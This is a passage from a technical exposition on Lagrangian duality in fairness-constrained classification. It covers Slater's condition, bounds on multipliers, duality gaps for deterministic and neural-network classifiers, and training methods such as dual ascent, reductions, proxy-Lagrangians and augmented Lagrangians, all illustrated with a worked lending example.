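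If μ is positive, dividing the inequality by μ turns its left side into the Lagrangian with multipliers λ_i/μ. The Lagrangian is then at least T for every classifier, so the dual function at these multipliers is at least T. It is also at most T by weak duality, so it equals T.

The proof fails only if μ = 0, and the strictly feasible point rules this out. With μ = 0 the inequality becomes

λ₁G₁(f) + … + λ_mG_m(f) ≥ 0 for every classifier f,

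with at least one λ_i positive. For a constant predictor, however, every G_i equals −ε, so the left side is −ε(λ₁ + … + λ_m), which is negative.

With one disparity, the argument can be drawn in a diagram with disparity on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical. The rules available to the attribute-blind lender fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0.47), (0.30, 0.20), (0, 0.53) and (−0.30, 0.80). The line through the first two corners has slope −0.9, and the whole parallelogram lies on or above it. A weight of μ = 0 would correspond to a vertical line at ε, which would give no lower bound on the error. Every classifier would have to lie on or to the right of that line, but the constant classifiers lie to its left, so μ cannot be 0. Border (2016), in *Constrained maxima and saddlepoints*, draws the same kind of diagram with the axes exchanged.

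### How large the multiplier can be

The strictly feasible point also limits the size of the multipliers. Let λ₁, …, λ_m now be optimal multipliers, and let c be a constant predictor. The Lagrangian at c cannot be lower than its minimum, which is T(ε), so

T(ε) ≤ err(c) − ε(λ₁ + … + λ_m).

Rearranging gives

λ₁ + … + λ_m ≤ (err(c) − T(ε))/ε.

This is a standard bound in optimisation. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) derives it in the same way, and *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) uses a version in which each multiplier is weighted by the slack in its own constraint. The bound takes a simple form here because constant predictors leave the same slack, ε, in every fairness constraint. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) uses a closely related lemma, which it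 credits to Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), to show that the set of optimal multipliers is bounded under Slater's condition.

The better of always yes and always no has an error rate of at most one half in any population. The multipliers therefore never sum to more than 1/(2ε), or 10 at a tolerance of 0.05. In the running example the best constant is to reject everyone, with an error rate of 0.47, and the bound is

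(0.47 − (0.47 − 0.9ε))/ε = 0.9.

That value is exactly the multiplier. A less accurate constant classifier gives a looser bound. A fair coin, with an error rate of 0.50, gives a bound of 1.2 at a tolerance of 0.1. The derivation also works with any other classifier that has zero disparity, and a more accurate one gives a tighter bound.

The bound matters to anyone computing the multipliers numerically. Zhang and colleagues give a training algorithm that alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting the multipliers, and it caps the multipliers' total size at a chosen number B. Even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data, their guarantee allows the disparity to exceed the tolerance by up to 1/B, so a low cap weakens the guarantee. A high cap slows convergence, because one term in the error after N rounds is proportional to B/√N. If the lender halves the tolerance and doubles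 the cap to match the bound, the algorithm needs four times as many rounds to keep that term the same size.

### The slope of the trade-off curve

Duality gives a second proof that the trade-off curve is convex, and with it the meaning of the multiplier. For each λ let m(λ) be the lowest value of err(f) + λD(f), without the term in ε. With one active direction,

T(ε) = the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of m(λ) − ελ.

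For a fixed λ, m(λ) − ελ is a straight line in ε with slope −λ. The trade-off curve is the upper envelope of these lines, so it is convex.

Let λ be the optimal multiplier at tolerance ε, and consider another tolerance ε′. The same λ still gives a valid lower bound there, so

T(ε′) ≥ m(λ) − ε′λ = T(ε) − λ(ε′ − ε).

A line with slope −λ therefore touches the curve at ε and lies on or below it elsewhere. If the curve is smooth at ε, its slope there is −λ. If several constraints share a tolerance, the slope is minus the sum of their multipliers.

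The multiplier is thus the rate at which the minimum error rate rises as the fairness tolerance ε is tightened. In the running example, tightening the tolerance by one percentage point raises the error rate by 0.009, or nine more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. At ε = 0.30, where the sloping part of the curve meets the flat part, every multiplier from 0 to 0.9 is optimal. Loosening the tolerance from there leaves the error rate unchanged, while tightening it adds nine mistakes per 1,000 applicants for each percentage point.

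### The right value but not always the right classifier

Strong duality means that the lowest constrained error equals the best lower bound. A classifier that minimises the penalised error at the optimal multiplier can still be unfair, and even if it is fair, it is not necessarily the most accurate fair classifier.

In the running example at λ = 0.9, all rules with l = 0 have the same penalised error, from rejecting everyone (h = 0) to approving all high scorers (h = 1). At a tolerance of 0.1, approving all high scorers violates the constraint, while rejecting everyone is less accurate than the constraint allows. The most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint, h = 1/3, is among the tied rules, but minimising the penalised error does not distinguish it from the others.

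Moving the weight slightly away from 0.9 does not produce a disparity of 0.1. Just below 0.9 the only minimiser is the unconstrained rule, with a disparity of 0.30, and just above 0.9 it is the constant classifier that rejects everyone, with a disparity of 0. Menon and Williamson describe a more extreme case, in which the penalised objective at the optimal multipliers is zero for every classifier, so every classifier minimises it.

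The constraint determines which of the classifiers tied for the lowest Lagrangian is optimal. If the multiplier is positive, the optimal classifier must use the whole tolerance, since otherwise its Lagrangian would be lower than its error and hence lower than T(ε), so here D = 0.1 and h = 1/3. The lender can implement this rule by applying the unconstrained rule to each applicant with probability one third and rejecting the applicant otherwise. With several constraints, a single tied classifier must satisfy all of them, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists.

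They also propose avoiding ties by rewarding the classifier for randomness. They subtract τ times the entropy of the decisions, a measure of their unpredictability, from the objective, where τ is a small positive number. The penalised problem then has a single minimiser for each multiplier, and its decision probabilities change smoothly with the multiplier. In the running example with τ = 0.01, the approval probability for high scorers falls gradually from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as λ passes through 0.9, reaching one third at about 0.91. With m labels, the entropy term raises the error by at most τ log m, which is 0.007 for two labels and τ = 0.01.

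### Exact parity

At ε = 0 the two inequalities are D(f) ≤ 0 and −D(f) ≤ 0. Constant classifiers still satisfy both, but no classifier can satisfy both strictly, so Slater's condition in its basic form fails. The multiplier bound also becomes useless, because it divides by ε.

A finite multiplier still exists, because every classifier f has a complement 1 − f, which approves with the probability that f rejects. If f approves 60% of A and 30% of B, then 1 − f approves 40% of A and 70% of B, so the disparity changes from 0.30 to −0.30. The sign also reverses under equal opportunity, equalised odds and accuracy parity. The attainable disparities therefore extend equally far on both sides of zero, so zero lies in the relative interior of the attainable set, meaning inside it rather than on its edge.

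The two classifiers at the ends of the range set lower and upper bounds on the multiplier λ. The example lender's lowest error at exact parity is 0.47, so strong duality requires err(f) + λD(f) ≥ 0.47 for every f. Approving all high scorers has error 0.20 and disparity 0.30, so λ must be at least 0.27/0.30 = 0.9. Approving only low scorers has error 0.80 and disparity −0.30, so λ can be at most 0.33/0.30 = 1.1. Every λ from 0.9 to 1.1 gives a dual value of exactly 0.47. In the diagram, these multipliers correspond to the lines that pass through the corner at (0, 0.47) and stay below the parallelogram.

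With several disparities, the mirror-image classifier 1 − f can replace the strictly feasible point in the step showing that the separating hyperplane gives the error nonzero weight. If that weight were zero, some combination of the disparities would be nonnegative for every classifier. Since replacing f with 1 − f reverses the sign of each disparity, the combination would also be nonpositive, and therefore zero, for every classifier. The hyperplane would then contain the whole set S, but the separation theorem allows us to choose one that does not.

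*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) obtains strong duality for exact equalities with a related argument. The paper treats 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 as a constraint with its own multipliers, and requires that some constant classifier f(x) = c, with 0 < c < 1, satisfy all the fairness equalities. This classifier meets Slater's condition because it satisfies both bounds strictly, and the condition requires linear equalities only to hold. The classifiers f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 1 don't meet the condition because each satisfies one of the bounds only with equality.

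When the features take infinitely many values, the interior of a set of classifiers needs a more careful definition. *Lagrange Multipliers and Duality with Applications to Constrained Support Vector Machine* (Nguyen, Sandine and Tran-Dinh, 2025) uses the quasi-relative interior. Roughly, a point belongs to it if, whenever one can move from the point in some direction and stay in the set, one can also move in the opposite direction, at least in the limit. The paper's theorem covers finitely many linear equalities if some point of the quasi-relative interior satisfies them. The fair coin, f(x) = ½, is such a point in the set of all randomised classifiers, since a lender can raise or lower any applicant's approval probability from one half.

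### A convex class with no finite multiplier

The lender can use the mirror image if any randomised classifier is allowed, or if mixtures of linear classifiers are allowed, since reversing the signs of the weights reverses the decisions. A requirement that rules only become more favourable as income rises, for example, excludes it. In a convex class without mirror images, exact parity may have no finite multiplier even though the duality gap is zero.

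A contrived example shows how this can happen. Suppose three quarters of each group have a score of 0.9 and the rest have a score of 0.5, and that postcodes reveal the group of everyone in the second category. A supplier offers one rule for each d from 0 to 0.25, along with all mixtures of these rules. The rule for d approves

- applicants with a score of 0.9 with probability ½ + ½√d,
- applicants from A with a score of 0.5 with probability ½ + 2d,
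- applicants from B with a score of 0.5 with probability ½ − 2d.

In this example, the rule with disparity d has an error rate of 0.5 − 0.3√d. Because this curve is convex, randomizing between rules does not lower the error at a given disparity. The only rule with zero disparity is a fair coin flip. No rule favours group B, so zero lies on the boundary of the attainable disparities.

The slope of the curve is −0.15/√d, which becomes infinitely steep as d approaches zero. For each positive tolerance the fair coin is strictly feasible, and a finite multiplier exists, as Slater's theorem promises. But it is 1.5 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 15 at a tolerance of 0.0001. At ε = 0, a multiplier λ of at least 0.3 gives the lower bound

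0.5 − 0.0225/λ.

The bound approaches the correct value of 0.5 as λ grows, so the duality gap is zero. No finite λ reaches that value, because at any finite λ some tiny disparity improves accuracy by more than the penalty it adds.

Slater's own example of failure, which Border reproduces, works the same way. The problem is to maximise x subject to −(1 − x)² ≥ 0, which only x = 1 satisfies. For a multiplier λ > 0, the maximum of x − λ(1 − x)² is 1 + 1/(4λ), which approaches the constrained maximum of 1 as λ grows but never equals it.

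### Finite linear programs

A linear program has a linear objective, linear constraints and finitely many variables. If it is feasible and its optimum is finite, the duality gap is zero and finite multipliers exist, even without a strictly feasible point. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states a theorem that a convex problem has multipliers at an optimum if either all its constraints are affine (linear apart from a constant term) or Slater's condition holds.

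In a linear program, the trade-off curve consists of finitely many straight pieces, each with a finite slope, so it cannot become vertical at its end as the square-root curve does. Border gives the example of maximising x over the numbers x ≤ 0 subject to x ≥ 0. The only feasible point, x = 0, meets the constraint with equality, so Slater's condition fails. Yet every λ ≥ 0 is a valid multiplier, because (1 + λ)x is highest at x = 0.

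Fairness problems are linear programs whenever the features take finitely many values and the lender may choose any approval probability for each value. Menon and Williamson use this fact to derive their penalised problem from the constrained one. The running example is a linear program with two variables, or four if the lender is group-aware. A problem that treats the observed frequencies in a dataset as the true probabilities is also a linear program, with one variable for each distinct set of features.

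Finite multipliers can still be very large. Suppose the supplier in the contrived example withdraws all its rules except the fair coin, the rule for d = 0.0001 and the rule for d = 0.25. Choosing the best mixture of the three is a linear program, so a finite multiplier exists at exact parity. But moving from the coin to the rule for d = 0.0001 lowers the error by 0.003 while raising the disparity by only 0.0001, so the multiplier must be at least 30.

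### Zhang and colleagues' direct proof

Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for attribute-blind randomised classifiers with any number of labels. They assume only that some classifier satisfies the constraints at zero tolerance, and they use constant predictors to guarantee this.

They consider the usual route through Slater's condition and reject it, on the grounds that their set of classifiers is "not even a linear vector space". They prove the result directly instead, in three steps:

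1. The optimal multipliers are bounded.
2. At the optimal multipliers, some minimiser of the penalised error satisfies all the constraints.
3. That minimiser has the lowest error of any fair classifier.

The set of classifiers is not a vector space, because a vector space must contain the sum of any two of its members, and the sum of two classifiers would assign probabilities that add up to 2. But Slater's theorem does not need a vector space. Border states it for a convex subset of a finite-dimensional space, and Nguyen and colleagues prove it for any non-empty convex subset of a Hilbert space, which can be infinite-dimensional, with finitely many inequality constraints. The separation in the proof takes place in a space with one axis for each constraint and one for the error, so the dimension of the set of classifiers does not matter.

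The problem Zhang and colleagues study meets the conditions of this version. Their classifiers form a convex subset of the Hilbert space of square-integrable functions, and the error and the disparities are linear and continuous on that space. There are finitely many constraints because there are finitely many groups and labels. Any classifier with zero disparity is strictly feasible at every positive tolerance, so their feasibility assumption implies Slater's condition in every case their theorem covers. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* follows the standard approach for the same kind of classifier, assuming Slater's condition and citing a textbook duality theorem by Luenberger.

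Their first step amounts to the multiplier bound from a strictly feasible point. They insert the classifier with zero disparity into the penalised problem and find that the lower bound falls without limit as the multipliers grow. Their proof is valid, but they could have obtained the zero gap from Slater's theorem. Their second and third steps also show that an optimal fair classifier exists and that it is one of the minimisers of the penalised error. Neither proof applies to a lender that must deploy a single deterministic rule or a single trained neural network, because the classes of such rules and networks are not convex.

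## Deterministic classifiers and neural networks, where a gap can remain

Suppose a lender must choose between two deterministic rules. One is constant, with an error rate of 0.40 and no disparity. The other has an error rate of 0.20 and a disparity of 0.30. At a tolerance of 0.10, the constant rule is strictly feasible, but a duality gap remains.

Only the constant rule satisfies the constraint, so the lowest error under the constraint is 0.40. With a multiplier λ on the disparity, the Lagrangian is

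0.40 − 0.10λ for the constant rule,

0.20 + 0.20λ for the accurate rule.

The smaller of these values is a lower bound on the constrained error. This bound is highest at λ = 2/3, where both values are 0.333, so the gap is 0.067.

Slater's theorem does not apply because it requires a convex problem as well as a strictly feasible point, and a set of two rules is not convex. A lender who may randomise can apply the accurate rule to each applicant with probability one third and the constant rule otherwise. This gives a disparity of 0.10 and an error rate of 0.333, which closes the gap.

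The same is true of any set of deterministic rules that includes a constant. The Lagrangian of a mixture is the weighted average of the Lagrangians of its rules, so no mixture can have a lower Lagrangian than the best single rule. Allowing mixtures therefore leaves the lower bound unchanged at every multiplier. But mixtures make the problem convex, so the best lower bound equals the error of the best mixture. The duality gap of a deterministic class therefore equals the accuracy the lender gives up by not randomising.

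In the running example, an attribute-blind lender who sees only scores can choose from four deterministic rules: approve everyone, nobody, only high scorers or only low scorers. At a tolerance of 0.10, only the first two comply, and the better of them has an error rate of 0.47. The best compliant randomised rule has an error rate of 0.38, so the gap is 0.09.

When there is a gap, a search over penalty weights λ can also miss the best compliant rule. If we add a third deterministic rule to the first example, with an error rate of 0.35 and a disparity of 0.10, it becomes the most accurate rule that complies. But the original accurate rule has a lower penalised error than the third rule whenever λ is below 0.75, and the constant rule does whenever λ is above 0.5, so no value of λ selects the third rule.

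### Two ways to recover convexity

Randomising over classifiers always closes the gap, but it can give two people with identical applications different answers. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a deterministic classifier is sometimes preferable, even if it is less accurate or slightly violates the constraint.

The other way keeps the rules deterministic but has two requirements. First, the class of rules must be decomposable, which means that for any two rules in the class and any region Z of the feature space, using one rule inside Z and the other outside it gives another rule in the class. Second, the data must be atomless, which means that no single value of the features has positive probability.

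The convexity then follows from Lyapunov's theorem. If μ₁, …, μ_k are finitely many atomless measures, each assigning a number to every region Z, then the set of attainable vectors (μ₁(Z), …, μ_k(Z)) is convex. The empty region gives the zero vector and the whole space gives the vector of totals, so for any α between 0 and 1, a single region has exactly the share α of every total.

To imitate a mixture of two rules f and f′, take four measures: the contributions of each region to the error of f, the disparity of f, the error of f′ and the disparity of f′. Some region Z contains the share α of all four. Using f inside Z and f′ outside gives

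error = α·err(f) + (1 − α)·err(f′),

disparity = α·D(f) + (1 − α)·D(f′).

The attainable pairs of disparity and error therefore form a convex set, and the separating-hyperplane proof works as before.

Suppose the lender in the running example also records the exact time of each application, which is uniform over the day and unrelated to group or repayment. The lender can then approve the high scorers who apply before 8 a.m. and reject everyone else. This rule uses no randomisation and approves a third of the high scorers, giving a disparity of 0.10 and an error rate of 0.38. A rejected applicant seems to have little reason to prefer it to a lottery.

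Both requirements often fail. If all the features are counts and categories, each combination that occurs is an atom, and a training set is always a finite collection of atoms. Most practical classes of models are not closed under splicing, because a spliced function can jump at the edge of Z. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) includes among its examples of classes that fail smooth functions and any family described by finitely many parameters, which covers neural networks of a fixed size. The set of all measurable functions is closed under splicing, but it contains functions of arbitrary complexity, so a learner with finite data can fit noise. Enlarging the class to eliminate the duality gap therefore tends to make learning from samples harder.

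### Bounds for neural networks

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not average their decisions, so choosing the parameters is not a convex problem. But a large network can approximate a wide range of functions, and choosing among all functions leaves no gap under the conditions above. The network's gap should therefore be small if it approximates these functions well.

An early bound of this kind comes from Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*. Suppose the networks can approximate every function in a larger convex class to within ν. Solving the dual problem on a sample then gives a nearly feasible network whose expected loss exceeds the constrained optimum by at most a sampling error plus

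(1 + sum of the multipliers) × M × ν.

M limits how fast the losses change with the network's output. The multipliers are those of the problem with every constraint tightened by Mν. With M = 1 and ν = 0.01, the extra term is 0.019 if the multipliers sum to 0.9 and 0.11 if they sum to 10. A richer network reduces this term but needs more data, and more data alone does not reduce it.

The theorem requires convex losses, a strongly convex objective and a strictly feasible network. For the common fairness constraints, a network with constant output is strictly feasible if the tolerance is larger than the tightening. Strong convexity is more limiting. The error rate is not strongly convex, so the theorem applies to losses that stand in for it, such as squared error.

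Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, drop the assumption that the losses are convex and allow equality constraints, such as exact demographic parity. Slater's condition cannot hold for an equality, so they assume instead that zero lies in the interior of the set of attainable constraint values. This means that for every sufficiently small vector of target disparities, some network has exactly those disparities.

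This assumption is usually mild for a single disparity. Reversing the signs in a network's last layer gives a network with the opposite disparity. If the disparity changes continuously with the parameters, gradually changing the first network's parameters into the second's produces every disparity in between. The assumption fails for the lender with two rules, which can only attain disparities of 0 and 0.30.

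With several groups, the assumption also excludes redundant constraints. Suppose the groups partition the population and each group's approval rate must equal the overall rate. The overall rate is the weighted average of the group rates, so the groups' deviations from it always average to zero with the same weights and cannot vary independently. Any one of the constraints follows from the others, so the lender has to drop one to satisfy the assumption.

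Under this and further assumptions, Barthakur and Chamon bound the difference between the constrained optimum and the dual value computed from a sample by

(1 + Γ)Lν + L·L_θ·R(ν) + (1 + Γ′)ζ.

Γ and Γ′ are sums of absolute multipliers, L bounds how fast the losses change with the output, and ζ is a sampling error that shrinks with more data. The first term resembles the earlier bound, and the middle term appears only with equality constraints. R(ν) is the greatest distance, in parameter space, from a network that satisfies the constraints to within Lν to the nearest one that satisfies them exactly, and L_θ bounds how fast outputs change with the parameters. Tightening an inequality leaves a subset of the previously feasible networks, but changing the target of an equality gives an entirely different set, and the middle term accounts for the distance between the two sets.

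The bound also requires the losses to be continuous. An approval rate jumps when an applicant crosses the cut-off, so the theorem covers only smoothed versions of the rates.

Barthakur and Chamon tested the method on the COMPAS data, using ten random 70/30 splits into training and test sets. They compared exact demographic parity with a two-sided tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the disparities were comparable to those under exact parity and the multipliers were indistinguishable. At 0.01, both differed noticeably. They take this as a reason to impose equality directly and avoid choosing a tolerance. But a looser tolerance permits a larger disparity, and requiring exact parity still means choosing a tolerance of zero.

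A second experiment fixed the rate of positive predictions in every group. A rate of 0.5 gave the same test accuracy as demographic parity, with similar disparities. Rates of 0.1 and 0.9 produced nearly constant classifiers. Some of this effect is unavoidable, since a classifier that approves 10% of people differs from one that rejects everyone on only 10% of them. In the running example, rejecting everyone has an error rate of 0.47, and approving 10% of each group can lower it only to 0.41.

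### How much data, and which model

Sampling errors matter more when the multipliers are large, as the factor 1 + Γ′ shows. The size of the multipliers depends on the Slater margin, the room to spare that a strictly feasible model leaves in the constraints. Rahimi and colleagues emphasise that this margin is a property of the population, so the amount of data that guarantees a good result generally depends on the population too. They argue that earlier guarantees share this dependence, even those stated as if one sample size worked for every population.

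The common fairness constraints are an exception with respect to the margin, since constant predictors guarantee a margin of ε in every population. But a smaller tolerance ε still requires more data. The bound on the multipliers is proportional to 1/ε and sampling errors typically shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a lender who halves ε needs about four times as much data for the same guarantee. Rahimi and colleagues also prove that for the very rich classes they study, no single sample size works for all populations, even without constraints.

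Those classes consist of kernel functions, which are weighted sums of similarity measures between data points. They are not closed under splicing, but they can approximate every function in a class that is, which is enough to make the duality gap zero even if the losses are not convex. The learner limits the functions' complexity and relaxes the limit as the sample grows. In this way, Rahimi and colleagues remove the fixed approximation term from the bound on the optimal value.

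Knowing the optimal value and the optimal multipliers does not always give the lender a model to deploy. In the two-rule example both rules minimise the Lagrangian at λ = 2/3. The constant rule is 0.10 below the tolerance and the accurate rule is 0.20 above it. What the optimality of the multiplier establishes is that some weighted average of these numbers is zero:

⅔ × (−0.10) + ⅓ × 0.20 = 0.

No single rule has that average as its own violation. In a convex problem with an attained minimum, some minimiser would.

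Rahimi and colleagues measure the problem by what they call the closure-realization gap, the distance between the averaged constraint values at the optimal multipliers and the values that individual optimal models achieve. If the dual function is smooth at its maximum, the gap is zero and one deterministic model suffices. In the two-rule example, the dual function has a kink at its maximum. When the gap is positive, their guarantee allows constraint violations up to the size of the gap. Their feasibility results also assume that the models learned from data converge in a suitable sense as the sample grows.

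Guarantees for neural networks have a related caveat. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which extends the theory to constraints that must hold at individual data points, proves that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian is nearly optimal and nearly feasible. It does not prove this for every minimiser, so training may find one that the guarantee does not cover.

### Dual ascent and why it oscillates

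The simplest training method based on multipliers is dual ascent, which repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimise the Lagrangian at the current multipliers.
2. Measure how far the model exceeds or falls short of each limit.
3. Add a fixed multiple of that amount to the corresponding multiplier, and replace any negative multiplier of an inequality with zero.

Consider the attribute-blind lender in the running example at a tolerance of 0.10, where the optimal multiplier is 0.9. If the lender starts at λ = 0.86 and changes λ by half the violation each time, the method goes round in a circle:

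| Round | λ | Rule that minimises the Lagrangian | Disparity minus tolerance | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | Approve all high scorers | +0.20 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.96 | Reject everyone | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.91 | Reject everyone | −0.10 | 0.86 |

Depending on when the lender stops, the last model has either a disparity of 0.30 or an error rate of 0.47. No single round produces the best fair rule, which has an error rate of 0.38. But if the lender uses the model from one of the three rounds, chosen at random for each applicant, it approves each high scorer with probability one third, which is the best fair rule.

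Barthakur and Chamon prove that the Lagrangian, averaged over all rounds, approaches the dual optimum, but their theorem gives no guarantee for the model from any particular round, including the last. The proof also assumes that training in step 1 always comes close to the lowest possible Lagrangian, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. In their experiments, they replaced full training with a single gradient step per round, and the final models were still feasible and performed well.

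### The reductions method

The method that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2018 turns the useful average into the output. They describe training as a game in which a learner chooses a classifier, a second player chooses the multipliers, and the learner pays the second player the value of the Lagrangian. The sum of the multipliers may not exceed a cap B. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The multiplier player starts with equal weights on all the constraints.
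2. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest Lagrangian at the current multipliers.
3. The algorithm averages all the classifiers so far and all the multipliers so far. If neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from its average, it stops.
4. Otherwise the multiplier player shifts weight towards the violated constraints, by a factor that grows exponentially with the violation, and the game returns to step 2.

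The second step is an ordinary training problem in which some mistakes carry larger penalties than others. In the running example, with demographic parity and groups of equal size, the learner adds 2λ to the penalty for approving anyone in group A and subtracts 2λ for anyone in group B. Two thirds of the high scorers are in A, so approving a high scorer adds an average penalty of 0.6 at λ = 0.9. This cancels the 0.6 gained in accuracy, so the rules tie at that multiplier. The lender needs group labels to set the penalties in training, but the finished classifier doesn't have to use them.

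The method outputs all the classifiers, and the lender draws one at random for each decision. Apart from sampling error, this randomized classifier's error rate exceeds the constrained optimum by at most 2ν, and its disparity exceeds the tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. The sampling error in each group's rate depends on the number of examples from that group, so small groups limit how well the method can enforce the constraint.

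With ν = 0.01 and B = 20, the disparity may exceed the tolerance by up to 0.051. For demographic parity between two groups, the general bound on the number of rounds is then about 100 million, though the algorithm stops earlier if the test in step 3 succeeds. A strictly feasible constant classifier gives a much better guarantee on the disparity because it limits the size of the multipliers. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proves that capping the multipliers at any value well above that limit keeps violations small. At a tolerance of 0.10, the theorem limits the excess disparity to about 0.002 for the same ν and B.

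Storing every classifier is a burden if each is a large network. Cotter and colleagues reduce the collection afterwards by solving a small linear program, which uses each stored model's error and constraint violations to find the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraints. An optimal mixture needs at most one more model than there are active constraints. In the dual ascent example it needs two models, one that approves all high scorers, with weight one third, and one that rejects everyone, with weight two thirds.

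For lenders who want a single deterministic model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search, which trains one classifier for each of many multipliers and picks the one with the best combination of accuracy and disparity. *FIFA* (2022), which combines their method with a technique for imbalanced data, recommends grid search for larger models because it uses less memory. The search can return only classifiers that minimise the Lagrangian at some multiplier, so it would miss the third rule described at the start of this section. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of dimensions to search. With four groups, Agarwal and colleagues count three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

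The game itself is less affected by having many constraints, because the bound on the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the game to more than two labels and to several fairness criteria at once, with the same kind of convergence guarantee, which is useful only if the criteria can all be satisfied together.

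### Surrogate constraints

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. This does not work directly on an approval rate, because a tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. Most methods therefore replace the rate with a smooth surrogate. Barthakur and Chamon, for example, use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the cut-off.

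A model can satisfy a surrogate constraint and badly violate the true one. The simplest surrogate compares the groups' average outputs. Suppose a group-aware model approves everyone with a positive output and assigns these outputs in the running example:

| | High scorers | Low scorers | Average output | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Group B | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |

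The average outputs are equal, so the surrogate disparity is zero, but the true disparity is 0.30 in favour of A. Adding 1 to every output changes the approval rates to 0.60 in A and 1.00 in B, so the model now favours B. The averages remain equal, and the surrogate disparity is still zero.

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove that surrogates of this linear kind never change under such shifts. They also find that the surrogates have little effect on complex models, because a flexible model can bring the averages together by giving a few people extreme outputs, which changes few decisions. In an experiment with 1,000 training examples from the Adult census data, tightening the surrogate constraint reduced the true disparity of simple models but did not change that of complex ones.

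Other surrogates are too strict. Since P_A(yes) − P_B(yes) equals P_A(yes) + P_B(no) − 1, one can bound the disparity from above by replacing each "yes" in A with max(0, 1 + f) and each "no" in B with max(0, 1 − f), where f is the model's output. These are hinge functions, a standard choice in machine learning. For a model with constant output c, the surrogate disparity is

max(0, 1 + c) + max(0, 1 − c) − 1,

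which is at least 1 for every c. A constant model therefore violates the surrogate constraint at any tolerance below 1, although its true disparity is zero. The general guarantee of feasibility is lost.

This can make the problem unsolvable. Lohaus and colleagues examine a published method that combines an upper and a lower surrogate and has a fairness guarantee. On their example dataset, when the upper and lower tolerances are equal, the method's constraints have no solution at any tolerance up to 1.13. True disparity cannot exceed 1, so on that dataset the guarantee either covers no model or permits any disparity.

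The proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues uses the surrogate only where it is indispensable. The learner needs gradients, so it trains on the surrogate constraints. The multiplier player only needs to know whether a constraint holds, so it measures the true rates. In each round:

1. The learner reduces a weighted sum of the error and the surrogate disparities.
2. The multiplier player evaluates the true disparities and moves weight from the error to the constraints that the model really violates, or back again if it satisfies them.

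The final mixture gives more probability to models from rounds where the error had a large weight. Because the players now use different functions, one player's gain is no longer the other's loss, and computing the usual equilibrium becomes intractable in general. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker equilibrium, which an efficient algorithm can find, is enough.

The resulting mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints. Its error is nearly as low as that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints, so the error guarantee still depends on the choice of surrogate. With hinge surrogates for demographic parity, constant classifiers do not satisfy the surrogate constraints, and there may be no model that does. If there is none, the guarantee does not limit the error. The proof that the violations are small also requires a model that satisfies the surrogate constraints with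 a margin.

A model that meets the true constraint on its training data may still violate it slightly on new people. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) reduce this problem by having the learner use a training set while the multiplier player checks the constraints on a separate validation set. There is only one multiplier per constraint, so adjusting the multipliers leaves much less room for overfitting than adjusting a network's parameters. Their bound on the constraint violation does not depend on the network's complexity.

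### The augmented Lagrangian

The methods that randomise close the gap by enlarging the set of classifiers. The augmented Lagrangian instead changes the penalty, so that the lower bound can reach the error of the best single model. If v is the amount by which a model exceeds the tolerance, the usual penalty λv becomes

λv + αv²,

with a second weight α > 0. Once v falls below −λ/(2α), the penalty stays at its minimum, so a model gains nothing by satisfying the constraint with more room than that.

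In the two-rule example, λ = 0 and α = 5 are enough to close the gap. The constant rule satisfies the constraint, so its penalised error stays at 0.40. The accurate rule exceeds the tolerance by 0.20, so its penalised error is 0.20 + 5 × 0.04, which is also 0.40. The lower bound is therefore 0.40. This does not make the lender's decisions more accurate, since randomising would still achieve an error of 0.333. But with the new penalty, we can find rules that we would miss with the old one. With λ = 0 and α = 4, the third rule has the lowest penalised error, at 0.35, compared with 0.36 for the accurate rule and 0.40 for the constant rule.

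*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) applies this approach to neural networks. Its algorithm trains the network on the augmented Lagrangian, raises or lowers each λ according to the violation of its constraint, and multiplies α by a fixed factor at regular intervals. The paper proves that the duality gap is zero if the losses are continuous and bounded, the set of allowed parameters is closed, and the nearly feasible networks with low loss form a bounded, closed set. A finite optimal pair of weights requires further conditions, including twice-differentiable losses and a condition on the problem's curvature at its solution. Approval rates with a sharp cut-off are not continuous, so the theory again applies to surrogates. Rahimi and colleagues object that such curvature conditions are restrictive, and that the additional weight needs tuning and can make the problem numerically unstable.

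In Boero and colleagues' experiment on the COMPAS data, the multipliers moved much more smoothly under the augmented Lagrangian than under the ordinary one. They also measured how often a prediction changed when they flipped the defendant's recorded gender and nothing else. The rate was 7.6% for the ordinary method's last model and 1.5% for the augmented method's last model, which was also slightly more accurate. Choosing at random among the ordinary method's models did about as well as the augmented method, but would require storing and running all of them.

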